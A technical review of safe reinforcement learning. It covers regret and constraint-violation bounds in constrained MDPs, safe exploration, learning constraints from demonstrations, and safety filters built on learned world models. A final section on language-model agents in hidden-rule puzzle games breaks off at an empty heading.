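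If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed Δ, the total excess grows much more slowly. Zuo and colleagues prove this for a stricter measure that adds up the excess at every step, so a safe step can't offset an unsafe one. Their algorithm's total is at most about H√(SAK) + S²AH² in general, and SAH/Δ + S²AH² when the minimum excess is Δ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the second bound doesn't depend on the number of episodes, K. Like Efroni and colleagues, they assume only that a safe policy exists.

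### Starting from a safe policy

An agent that already knows a safe policy can do better. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that this policy's expected cost, c⁰, is strictly below the limit, d. They prove that their algorithm, OptPess-LP, then keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. The agent repeats the safe policy until it has a good estimate of that policy's cost, then picks the most promising policy that would stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. Its regret still grows with √K, but also in proportion to 1/(d − c⁰).

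They prove a weaker result for an agent that knows c⁰ but not which policy achieves it: V(K) stays below a constant, however long the agent learns. V(K) allows offsets, and the algorithm does exceed the limit in its early episodes.

Even zero violation in this sense allows unsafe actions, because the limit applies to an expected cost. Say the delivery robot may average 0.1 collisions per delivery, and its usual route averages 0.02. A new route might cause a collision every time. If the robot takes the new route on a share λ of its deliveries, it stays within the limit as long as

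0.02(1 − λ) + λ ≤ 0.1,

which allows λ up to about 8%. Over 1,000 deliveries, it could crash about 80 times on the new route without a violation in the theorem's sense. The gap between the usual cost and the limit works as a budget for experiments. When the limit is zero there is no such budget, and since costs can't be negative, no policy can be strictly below the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover absolute prohibitions.

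Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, worked out how much reward this kind of caution costs. Let m be the known policy's margin below the limit and ρ the largest margin any policy can achieve. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, mixes trial policies with the known one, as the robot does above, until it finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2. It then uses that policy as its new safe baseline. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the environment, its regret is at most about

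√K/ρ + 1/(mρ),

and with high probability it satisfies the constraints in every episode. They also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on K, m and ρ, except by logarithmic factors. With m = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the formula gives 11,000. The corresponding figure for an algorithm that keeps its original baseline, √K/m, is 100,000. A poor starting policy thus costs the agent reward instead of causing violations.

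The agent needs some such starting point. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay within the limit in every episode and keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, even in very simple problems. It adds that a "do-nothing" policy is often available in practice.

### Predicting that an action is safe

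If a limit applies to every action, the agent can't experiment even occasionally and has to establish that an action is safe before trying it. This is possible if similar actions have similar consequences. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system's settings, relies on this similarity. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it starts with a few settings known to be safe and a known maximum rate at which the measure of safety can change between settings.

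Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the idea to agents that move around. Their algorithm classifies a state s as safe if a state s′ that it already considers safe satisfies

l(s′) − L · dist(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety score at s′, L is the most the score can change per unit of distance, and h is the lowest safe score. If a rover's score is at least 0.6 where it stands, the threshold is 0 and the score changes by at most 0.2 per metre, then everywhere within three metres is safe. By taking measurements near the edge of this area, the rover can extend it. It enters a new state only if it can also get back through safe ones.

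Under these conditions, the agent will with high probability explore everything it can safely reach without breaking a rule, so an agent can learn a rule without breaking it. But this agent already knows where each move will take it and has to learn only which places are safe. Its measure of safety also has to change gradually from place to place. A robot that measured only the slope beneath it would get no warning of a staircase, because the floor is flat right up to the edge. A sensor that measured the distance to the edge would help. The file room has no such gradual signal, because it is off limits only because of a sign.

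The agent may also be unable to reach the best option safely. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt, starting from a small safe set, may never reach the true optimum. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore aims only for the best option the algorithm can safely reach.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove that safe learning can be impossible. Suppose an agent knows everything about the actions in its safe set but can't infer that any other action is safe, and the best permitted action is better than every action in that set by at least g. Any algorithm that reliably obeys the constraint then does worse than the best permitted action by at least g in every round.

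Sridharan and Yoo give the example of a constraint f · a ≤ 0, where f is unknown and the only action known to be safe is a = 0, which means doing nothing. That action makes the product zero whatever f is, so the agent learns nothing about f from it. If the agent can start with small actions in every direction, it can learn from them what larger ones would do. Sridharan and Yoo prove that, with linear losses and a linear constraint, the agent can then avoid violations while its regret grows only with √T over T rounds.

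Doing nothing is therefore a useful starting point when the limit is on average cost, because it leaves a margin that the agent can use for experiments. If the limit applies to every action instead, the agent may learn nothing this way.

### Being able to come back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) require only that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They call a policy δ-safe if the agent can get home with probability at least δ when someone recalls it at a random moment.

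The agent has to know how to get home, not just that a way exists. For example, a door might lock behind a robot when it enters a room with two other exits, one leading home and the other to the stairs. A way home exists, but the robot would have to guess which exit to take, so entering the room is unsafe. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their approach also depends on learning about some actions before trying them, from their similarity to other actions.

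Recoverability allows the delivery robot to test locked doors and keeps it away from the stairs. But it doesn't keep the robot out of the file room, because the robot can always drive out again.

### Watching someone who keeps the rules

An agent can also infer rules from the behaviour of someone who already follows them, an approach known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In Scobee and Sastry (2019), *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows the reward and looks for the constraints that best explain the demonstrations. If C is a set of constraints, a route ξ that obeys them has the probability

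P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C),

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the routes that C permits. Routes that break a constraint have probability zero.

Suppose a delivery earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1. The route through the file room takes 6 steps, the corridor 8, and a loop past the kitchen 20, so their rewards are 44, 42 and 30. A person makes ten deliveries, all through the corridor.

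| Assumed constraints | Probability of ten corridor deliveries |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000000006 |
| File room forbidden | 0.99994 |
| File room and kitchen loop forbidden | 1 |

The deliveries are strong evidence of a rule against the file room, because the person gave up two points each time to avoid it. They provide almost no evidence about whether the kitchen loop is forbidden, because a person in a hurry would avoid it even if no rule forbade it.

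Forbidding the loop still raises the probability very slightly, so a method that only maximized probability would forbid everything the person didn't do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraint learning typically has this result. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that methods often look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This makes them more likely to make the opposite mistake, which is to allow something forbidden. If the kitchen loop really is forbidden, a robot that assumes it is allowed will break the rule the first time the corridor is blocked.

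Kim and colleagues propose solving this by collecting demonstrations of several tasks. If the person also delivers to the kitchen and uses the loop, the loop must be allowed. If they take a longer route to the kitchen instead, the loop is probably forbidden.

The ambiguity is worse when the agent doesn't know the reward, since the person might avoid the file room because they dislike it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this by inferring shared constraints and individual preferences together. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid separating constraints from preferences. If two policies each keep the expected cost within the limit, so does any random mixture of them, because its expected cost is an average of theirs. Their method builds its safe set from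 such mixtures, which guarantees safety but can leave out permitted behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

Demonstrations may also reveal only the edge of a forbidden area. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that if a skilled person passes up a more efficient path, something on that path must be unsafe. But the agent can be certain which state is unsafe only if it knows that every other state on the path is safe. It can therefore identify only unsafe states within one step of safe ones, and the interior of the area remains uncertain.

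### Violations during learning and afterwards

A bound on cumulative violation doesn't determine when the violations occur. A total of 100 over 10,000 episodes could come from a violation of 1 in each of the first 100 episodes, or from a violation of 0.01 in every episode.

An agent that gets clear feedback can eventually stop breaking the rules. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that agents receiving a damage signal when they violate a constraint can identify every unsafe action in a finite expected time. In a small example in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent entered the failure region four times in 20 training episodes, the last time in episode 15. By the end, its policy avoided failure from nearly every state where that was still possible.

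Designers can also decide how much violation to accept from the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which lets the policy exceed the limit slightly, from strict feasibility, which doesn't. The algorithm plans with a slightly higher limit than the real one for relaxed feasibility, and a slightly lower one for strict feasibility, to leave room for its own errors.

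In practice, setting the limit to zero doesn't ensure zero violations. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested several standard algorithms that learn without a model of the environment. With a limit of zero, they still committed violations after training had converged. The paper describes a paradox that may help explain this. An agent needs data about danger to learn to avoid it, but a safe agent collects very little.

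## How often do robots that plan with learned models break safety limits?

A robot can avoid some real collisions by practising inside a learned model, where collisions do no damage. In simulated benchmarks, the best of these robots take very few unsafe actions by the end of training. During training, they tend to take more than robots given the true rules of their environment, but fewer than robots that learn without a model. There is no general rate, because the counts depend heavily on the task and nearly all come from simulation.

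### Keeping predicted cost within a limit

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical planner. At each step it draws 500 random action sequences, each 15 steps long, and uses the learned model to predict their reward and cost. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest cost. It then draws new sequences similar to the ones it kept. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action of a resulting sequence and plans again.

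The cost limit covers a whole episode, so the planner has to scale it down. A plan of H steps passes if

(predicted cost / H) · L < d,

where L is the length of the episode and d is the limit. With a limit of 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan must have a predicted cost below 0.03. A single predicted collision, which costs 1, rules a plan out, but so does a prediction error of 0.03 in a perfectly safe plan. Huang and colleagues therefore didn't set the limit to zero. Their model could predict a small positive cost even in completely safe states, and then no plan would have passed.

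A loose limit, by contrast, can allow too many violations. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that if every three-step plan is allowed up to one violation, a 200-step episode could accumulate about 70.

Planning at every step is slow, so designers often train a policy inside the model instead. The policy practises on simulated sequences, and training maximizes

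R − λ(C − d),

where R and C are the predicted reward and cost. The penalty λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit. With either method, the limit applies to predicted cost, and actual cost can exceed it by as much as the model is wrong.

### The same controller with true and learned dynamics

Few studies test the same controller with both the true dynamics and learned ones. The closest is by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They built a safety filter, a program that checks each action a robot proposes and takes over if the robot is about to lose its last chance to avoid a failure. They tested it on a Dubins car, a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with one obstacle in its way.

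One version of the filter had the car's true position, the true dynamics and the exact shape of the obstacle. The other learned from camera images and collision labels from 2,000 recorded drives with random steering. Both used the same learning method. From 250 starting states where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the filter with the true rules failed to avoid it 4 times (1.6%) and the one with the learned model failed 10 times (4%). The gap is small enough that another training run might change it.

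The learned filter also tended to err on the side of caution. It wrongly classified 1.4% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the other filter, but it raised more false alarms. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the training drives, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. It became too cautious because the missing data covered an escape route. If the data had left out a danger instead, the filter would have classified unsafe states as safe.

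*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) counted violations during training as well. The agents crossed a grid with unsafe squares or drove a car, whose controls sometimes stuck, up to a cliff edge. A shield, which works much like a safety filter, looked a few steps ahead using either the true simulator or a learned model. The table shows total violations during training, averaged over five runs. The last column is for CPO, an algorithm that learns a policy without a model.

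| Task | Shield with true simulator | Shield with learned model | Learned model, no shield | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 0 | 1,262 | 2,306 | 16,455 |
| Randomly generated grids | 0 | 14,018 | 15,309 | 18,705 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 24 | 58 | 90 | 973 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 80 | 92 | 158 | 3,126 |

Learning the dynamics raised the number of violations in every task, but only slightly in the last one. In that task the controls stuck unpredictably, so even the shield with the true simulator allowed 80 violations. Some of the learned shield's violations happened early in training, when the researchers left it off so that the model could improve. The two shields also searched in different ways, so the dynamics weren't the only difference between them.

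After training, the agent shielded by a learned model no longer fell off the cliff more often than the one shielded by the true simulator. Neither fell in the easier version, and in the harder one they fell 0.18 and 0.22 times per episode, respectively. In the grids, the agent with the learned model still committed 0.3 violations per 500-step episode on the fixed map and 4.5 on the random ones, while the agent with the true simulator committed none.

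The size of the model's error matters less if the robot gets some warning before it breaks a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) tested one intervention method with an accurate model and a biased one. With the biased model and a sparse cost signal, violations kept accumulating throughout training. There were far fewer with a shaped cost, which increases more gradually.

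A shield that has to estimate which actions are safe may also interrupt the robot more often. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a shield that was given the safe actions and one that estimated them both kept violations to 0.0% of episodes, compared with 4.6% for an unshielded agent. Early in training, the estimating shield aborted many more attempts than the other shield.

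A planner given the true dynamics can still be unsafe if it looks only a short way ahead. Huang and colleagues ran a planner with the true simulator but without SafeDreamer's network that predicts safety violations beyond the 15-step plan. It had trouble staying safe among moving obstacles. It also tried only 150 action sequences at a time, because the simulator was slow.

Longer plans depend more on the model's accuracy, though. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), several planners overestimated the reward their plans would earn, by about 2.1 points with 10-step plans and 2.5 with 30-step plans. A more sophisticated search barely changed this error, which probably came mostly from how the researchers trained the value estimates.

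The rules an agent is given can also be wrong. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes a simulated quadrotor whose designers supplied a model with 150% of its true mass and moment of inertia. A controller that relied on this model broke its limits, while one that learned a correction from flight data stayed within them. The learning controller used a Gaussian process, which gives a confidence interval for each prediction, and kept further from the limit where the interval was wider. *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark suite, includes this controller and supplies the equations of each environment, so researchers could use it to run the missing comparison between learned and true dynamics.

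### A margin for the model's errors

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar margin to predicted cost. Their method, CAP, requires

E[Σₜ (cₜ + κuₜ)] ≤ d,

leaving out discounting. Here c is the predicted cost of a step, u measures the model's uncertainty and κ sets the size of the margin. In small environments, u is 1/√n for an action the agent has tried n times in that state.

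Suppose the delivery robot may average 0.1 collisions per delivery and its model predicts 0.04 for a new route. Treat the route as a single action and let κ be 0.2. After four tries the inflated cost is 0.04 + 0.2/√4 = 0.14, so the robot rejects the route. After 100 tries it would be 0.06, but a robot that rejects the route never gets that far. CAP deals with this by adjusting κ after every episode:

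κ ← κ + α(J − d),

where J is the actual cost of the episode and α is a small positive number. As long as the robot stays below its limit, κ falls. Once it reaches 0.12, the robot can try the route again.

Ma and colleagues prove that with a large enough margin, every policy used during training satisfies the real limit with high probability. But the margin in the proof is often so large that no policy passes, so in practice they use the adjustable version, which the proof doesn't cover.

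A test of CAP used 100 random eight-by-eight grids, where each policy's true cost could be computed. An agent that learned the dynamics and used no margin ended up with nearly the same reward and cost as one with the true dynamics. But while learning, it used the largest number of unsafe policies, meaning policies whose average cost exceeds the limit. Agents with a fixed margin used fewer, and CAP used none in any grid.

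For larger tasks, CAP measures uncertainty with several networks trained on the same data. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot runs under a speed limit of half an unconstrained expert's speed. This made the cost limit 152, and CAP's average cost at the end of training was 144.3. In Car-Racing, where the agent sees an image of the track and should never skid, the cost limit was zero and CAP's average cost was 0.4.

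### Nearly zero cost

SafeDreamer reduced costs further on tasks with camera images. It builds on DreamerV3, a widely used method that compresses observations into a short list of numbers, predicts how these will change, and trains a policy on the predictions. Huang and colleagues tested it on five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons among obstacles. The limit was a cost of 2 per 1,000-step episode. The version that trains a policy inside the model earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a model, and its cost was 94.3% lower.

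On other tasks, SafeDreamer had a much lower average cost per episode than plain DreamerV3, which ignores cost. The average was 0.04 instead of 580 in Car-Racing, and 0.43 instead of 56 on a simulated Formula One track. In a driving simulator with other traffic, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives but still averaged a cost of 2.2, or about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road. These figures are for trained agents and don't include violations during training.

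Latyshev and colleagues tried to keep costs low without giving up so much reward. Their agent, SPOWL, has a cautious policy and a planner. It follows the plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the policy's and its predicted cost is no higher. The plan therefore has to meet a standard that changes as the agent learns, rather than a fixed limit.

The experiment compared agents on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using sensor readings instead of images. Each cell in the table gives the average cost per 1,000 training steps, then the reward per episode at the end of training. PPO-Lagrangian learns a policy without a model, here with a cost limit of 2. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model but ignores cost.

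| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 13; 27 | 16; 12 | 22; 9 | 52; 28 |
| Same, more obstacles | 28; 14 | 22; 5 | 40; 2 | 164; 27 |
| Point robot, push box | 10; 19 | 7; 13 | 12; 2 | 35; 21 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 27; 10 | 16; 0 | 40; 0 | 122; 33 |
| Car, reach goals | 11; 31 | 13; 7 | 21; 4 | 56; 35 |
| Doggo (four legs), reach goals | 29; 19 | 26; 1 | 25; 0 | 66; 28 |
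| Ant (four legs), reach goals | 28; 39 | 22; 0 | 22; 0 | 68; 61 |

By the end of training, SPOWL's safety cost per episode had fallen to between 0.3 and 5.4. SafeDreamer's cost was at or near zero on five tasks, but SafeDreamer earned almost no reward on three of them. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL still violates safety limits early in training.

### Learning a model or only a policy

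The table also compares SPOWL, which learns a model of the dynamics, with PPO-Lagrangian, which learns without one. Neither was given the dynamics. SPOWL had a lower cost during training on five of the seven tasks. On the other two, PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost but learned almost nothing. TD-MPC2, which learns a model but doesn't use it to avoid costs, had the highest cost on every task, so a learned model only helps if the agent uses it for that purpose.

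A model can reduce violations because the agent needs less practice in the real environment. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) used 10 to 20 times fewer training samples to match the performance of algorithms without a model, and satisfied the constraints about equally well. If the violation rate per step is the same, an agent that trains for a tenth as many steps commits about a tenth as many violations.

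The results of Ma and colleagues separate the two effects. In Car-Racing, CAP broke the limit in 93 of its 200 training episodes. FOCOPS, an algorithm without a model, needed 1,000 episodes to earn a similar reward and broke the limit in 581 of them. FOCOPS had about six times as many violations, but the rates were similar, at 47% of episodes for CAP and 58% for FOCOPS. In HalfCheetah, CAP had both fewer violations and a much lower rate. It exceeded the speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 episodes, compared with 203 of 1,000 for FOCOPS and 108 of 1,000 for PPO-Lagrangian.

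Early counts of violations can be misleading. After 100 episodes of HalfCheetah, the agents without a model had never broken the speed limit because they hadn't yet learned to run fast enough to exceed it.

The shield experiments gave mostly similar results. In three of the four tasks, the agent without a model committed two to four times as many violations per step as the unshielded agent with a model. The comparison is per step because the agent without a model trained twice as long on the grids and five times as long on the cliff task. On the randomly generated grids, it committed fewer violations per step, perhaps because the other agent's model was least accurate there.

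The algorithms in all these comparisons differ in more than the model. Using a model also brings a different kind of risk. Yu, Zou and colleagues note in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) that an agent whose model is wrong may treat unsafe states as safe. An agent without a model can also misjudge states, but it learns directly from what happened rather than from predictions that may repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

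### Why a safety filter can approve an unsafe action

The filter of Nakamura and colleagues assigns each state s a value

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where ℓ(s) is negative if the robot has already failed and s′ is the state that follows action a. A negative value therefore means that the robot will fail whatever it does. In one test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The blocks had fallen by step 28 of one recording, but V was negative from step 14, when they began to tip.

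The filter uses the learned model to predict the state after a proposed action, and allows the action if the value function V scores that state above a threshold. The filter also learned V from sequences simulated by the same model, so an error in the model can affect both the predicted state and its score.

A car that drives at 1 metre per second and can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second has a turning circle with a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 metres. If it is heading straight for a wall, it must start turning at least 0.8 metres away. On a surface where it moves 1.5 times as fast, it needs 1.2 metres. A filter that learned on the normal surface will let it drive on until it is 0.8 metres from the wall, which is too late to avoid a collision.

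The model may also predict impossible recoveries. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data didn't include a robot entering the failure region. When the researchers used the learned model to simulate this, it predicted that the robot would jump out of the region to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that the failure region is harmless.

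The model may also lack the relevant information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that a network trained only to predict its own next internal state can succeed while discarding features that matter for safety. If the internal state doesn't record how full a cup is, no filter that relies on it can prevent a spill.

Learned filters let many failures through even without a deliberate change to the environment. In the block-lifting task, a policy trained with DreamerV3 and a penalty for knocking blocks over still knocked them over in 18 of 50 runs without the filter and in 10 with it.

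### Filters that respond to prediction errors

Cao and Bansal, whose slippery zone appeared earlier, designed a filter that measures how wrong its model is while the robot moves. At every step it compares the internal state the model predicted, ẑ, with the state z inferred from the new camera image. It then judges the next action by the worst state within a distance q of the prediction:

V̄ = min V(z), for all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

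The distance q grows, up to a fixed maximum, when recent errors have exceeded it too often, and shrinks when they haven't. The filter interferes little when the model is accurate. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, q grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They compared it with an unfiltered policy and three other filters, all using models trained by DreamerV3. LatentSafe, Nakamura and colleagues' filter, doesn't adapt during use. UNISafe treats states as unsafe when several predictors disagree, but its predictors didn't disagree in the slippery zone. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when a state's value doesn't match a target computed from the next state's value. But both numbers come from the same value function, which had learned from the faulty model. The numbers still matched for several steps after the car had sped up, and the car crashed.

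In a second test, a simulated Franka Panda, a common robot arm, had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Its model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. Each run ended in success, failure (the vase fell) or incompletion (neither). Cao and Bansal plot the three rates without giving percentages, so only the ranking is clear.

When the model had only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. LatentSafe tended to intervene only after the vase had tipped too far. The researchers then made the model worse by giving it the wrong time step or camera images up to four steps old. With these added errors, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task incomplete, because it classified so many states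 as unfamiliar that the arm stalled. The new filter also left the task incomplete more often than before, because the policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

In the third test, a real Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. A throw that missed counted as a failure. The researchers replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. With camera images ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

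Replaying recorded motions makes for a fair comparison, but it doesn't show how a robot's own policy would react after the filter intervenes. The formal guarantee is also weak. With the settings of the simulated arm, it says that with 95% probability the prediction error exceeds q on at most a share

0.3 + 17/T

of the T steps in a run, or about 39% of steps when T is 200. It covers the size of the errors, not the number of accidents, and assumes that the run resembles those used to set the maximum for q. The filter also gets no warning until the robot meets the unfamiliar conditions, as in the slippery zone.

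### Learned simulators and real failures

Some learned models generate video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action. Researchers can train policies in such a simulator, or test them there before trying them on hardware. Simulated safety tests are appealing because showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 real runs without a failure, and a policy that does fail may break something.

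However, there is little evidence on how well these simulators predict real safety failures. In their survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that produce plausible futures, models that also predict how actions change those futures, and models whose predictions measurably improve decisions. A convincing video shows only that a model can produce plausible futures. They list calibrating uncertainty and testing whether actions have the right effects among the field's open problems.

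Safety failures are probably harder to predict than ordinary motion because they are rarer in the recordings. He, León and Belardinelli found that an agent with a perfect shield learned a poorer model of its grid than an agent with a learned shield. They suggest that the first agent couldn't represent unsafe squares well because it never entered them. A simulator trained mainly on successful demonstrations could have the same gap and make a dangerous policy look safe.

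The hardware studies avoided this gap by staging failures. Cao and Bansal recorded 500 throws, of which 150 failed. Nakamura and colleagues also tested their filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, and 150 of their 1,300 recordings were deliberate spills. For a policy trained on poor demonstrations, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which means a fall from 11 to 4 with 15 runs each. Both studies tested whether a filter prevents failures, not whether a simulator can predict how often they will happen. Spilled sweets and dropped tomatoes cost almost nothing, so the researchers could collect the failures they needed. They would have to get those examples some other way for a robot near a staircase or a person.

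## Do language-model agents do worse when they must discover the rules?

In text games, where most mistakes do little harm, researchers can hide the rules from a language-model agent, let it make mistakes, and compare it with the same agent given the rules. Agents usually do better with the rules, as long as they are capable enough to apply them. But nearly all of these experiments measure success or reward, rather than how many times agents break the rules while discovering them.

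### Puzzles with hidden rules

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built puzzle games in which an agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid. The agent can move in four directions, submit its path or reset the level. Moving into a wall has no effect. If a submitted path breaks a hidden rule, the game rejects it, highlights the cells where it went wrong and clears it.

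Each model played with three prompts. One had no extra text, one added a card with the game's true rules, and the third, a control, added about as much text as the card. The control text explained which action moved in which direction but otherwise gave only general advice, such as testing one hypothesis at a time. The models played the first five levels of eight games, five times each. The table shows the average score out of 100, then the number of runs out of 40 in which the model solved all five levels.

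| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9; 30 | 63.6; 34 | 97.8; 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7; 25 | 68.8; 30 | 98.6; 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0; 5 | 9.1; 6 | 10.1; 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on other puzzles | 15.9; 7 | 20.2; 8 | 47.7; 31 |

The score measures how efficiently the agent solves each level. A solved level earns

min((S_ref / S_agent)², 1.15),

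where S_agent is the number of actions the agent took and S_ref is the average number taken by people who solved the level without knowing the rules. An unsolved level earns zero. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels solved.

Rejected attempts lower the score only by adding actions. Suppose people averaged 20 actions on a level whose shortest valid path takes nine moves and a submission. An agent that submits that path on its first attempt uses 10 actions and scores the maximum of 1.15. With one rejected attempt of the same length, it uses 20 actions and scores 1, and with two it uses 30 and scores 0.44. But an agent that makes 20 unnecessary moves before submitting that path also scores 0.44, so the score can't be converted into a violation rate.

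The caps also hide some rejections. An agent that made one rejected attempt on every level like this one would still score 100 for the game. Opus 5's uncapped score averaged 356 when it was given the rules and 153 when it wasn't. A score of 356 corresponds to roughly half as many actions as people needed, which allows far fewer rejected attempts.

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could evidently apply the rules once they had them, so their main difficulty was discovering them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, had trouble even when given the rules, and its gain of 2.1 points is well within the variation between runs. All the models in this test ran with extended reasoning off, which may have hurt Qwen. On a separate set of games without rule cards, it scored 6.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 2.1 with reasoning off.

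The last row of the table shows that Qwen could learn to use rules. Ning and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 22 other puzzle games whose rules were hidden. The training raised its score by about 8 points without the rule card and by almost 38 with it. The trained model might have scored higher, but 57% of its responses with the rule card contained no moves, because it wrote about the rules until it ran out of space. Each time this happened, the software made a random move and counted it as one of the agent's actions.

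### Training with and without the rules

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, on four games, with and without the rules in its prompt. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and in 2048, slides numbered tiles together. In Minesweeper, each safe square shows how many mines are next to it.

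The agent earned more reward with the rules in Sokoban, FrozenLake and 2048, and in Sokoban it barely improved without them. But in Minesweeper it earned more without the rules. Meng and colleagues suggest that the revealed numbers provide enough feedback to learn from, and that the text of the rules may have distracted the agent from the image or made it too cautious. They report only reward, so we can't tell whether the agent was more cautious with the rules and set off fewer mines even though it earned less.

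They also tested whether recent experience can replace stated rules. One version of the agent saw only the current screen, another also saw its last two or four screens and actions, and a third saw this history together with the rules. The agent with history alone did much better than the one with only the current screen. It nearly matched the agent with both history and rules in FrozenLake and 2048, and beat it in Minesweeper. In Sokoban, history helped, but the agent that also had the rules still did better.

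Sokoban differs because some of its mistakes are permanent. An agent that walks into a wall can see immediately that nothing moved. If it pushes a box into a corner, the box moves and play continues, but the agent can no longer win unless that corner is a target. It may not discover this until many moves later, when its short history no longer includes the push. The longer history helped most in Sokoban, which fits this explanation. Pushing a box into a corner is more like an unsafe action than an invalid one, because the game allows it and the agent can't undo it.

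### Leaving out the list of legal moves

A smaller change to the prompt can also affect performance. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to play tic-tac-toe, either with or without a list of legal moves at each turn. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the average score is the share of games won minus the share lost. Against a random opponent, the agent averaged 0.75 with the list and 0.45 without it.

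The prompt also included the board, with a 0 in every empty square, so the agent could get everything in the list from the board. The drop therefore probably came from the difficulty of working out the legal moves, not from a missing rule.

The experiment doesn't show how many illegal moves the agent made. In training, the agent lost 5 points whenever the software couldn't find a valid action in its answer and had to choose one at random. But the study defines the set of actions as all nine squares, so it isn't clear whether choosing an occupied square triggered the penalty. The lost return may be due partly to illegal moves and partly to poor choices among legal ones.

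### Finding a rule and acting on it

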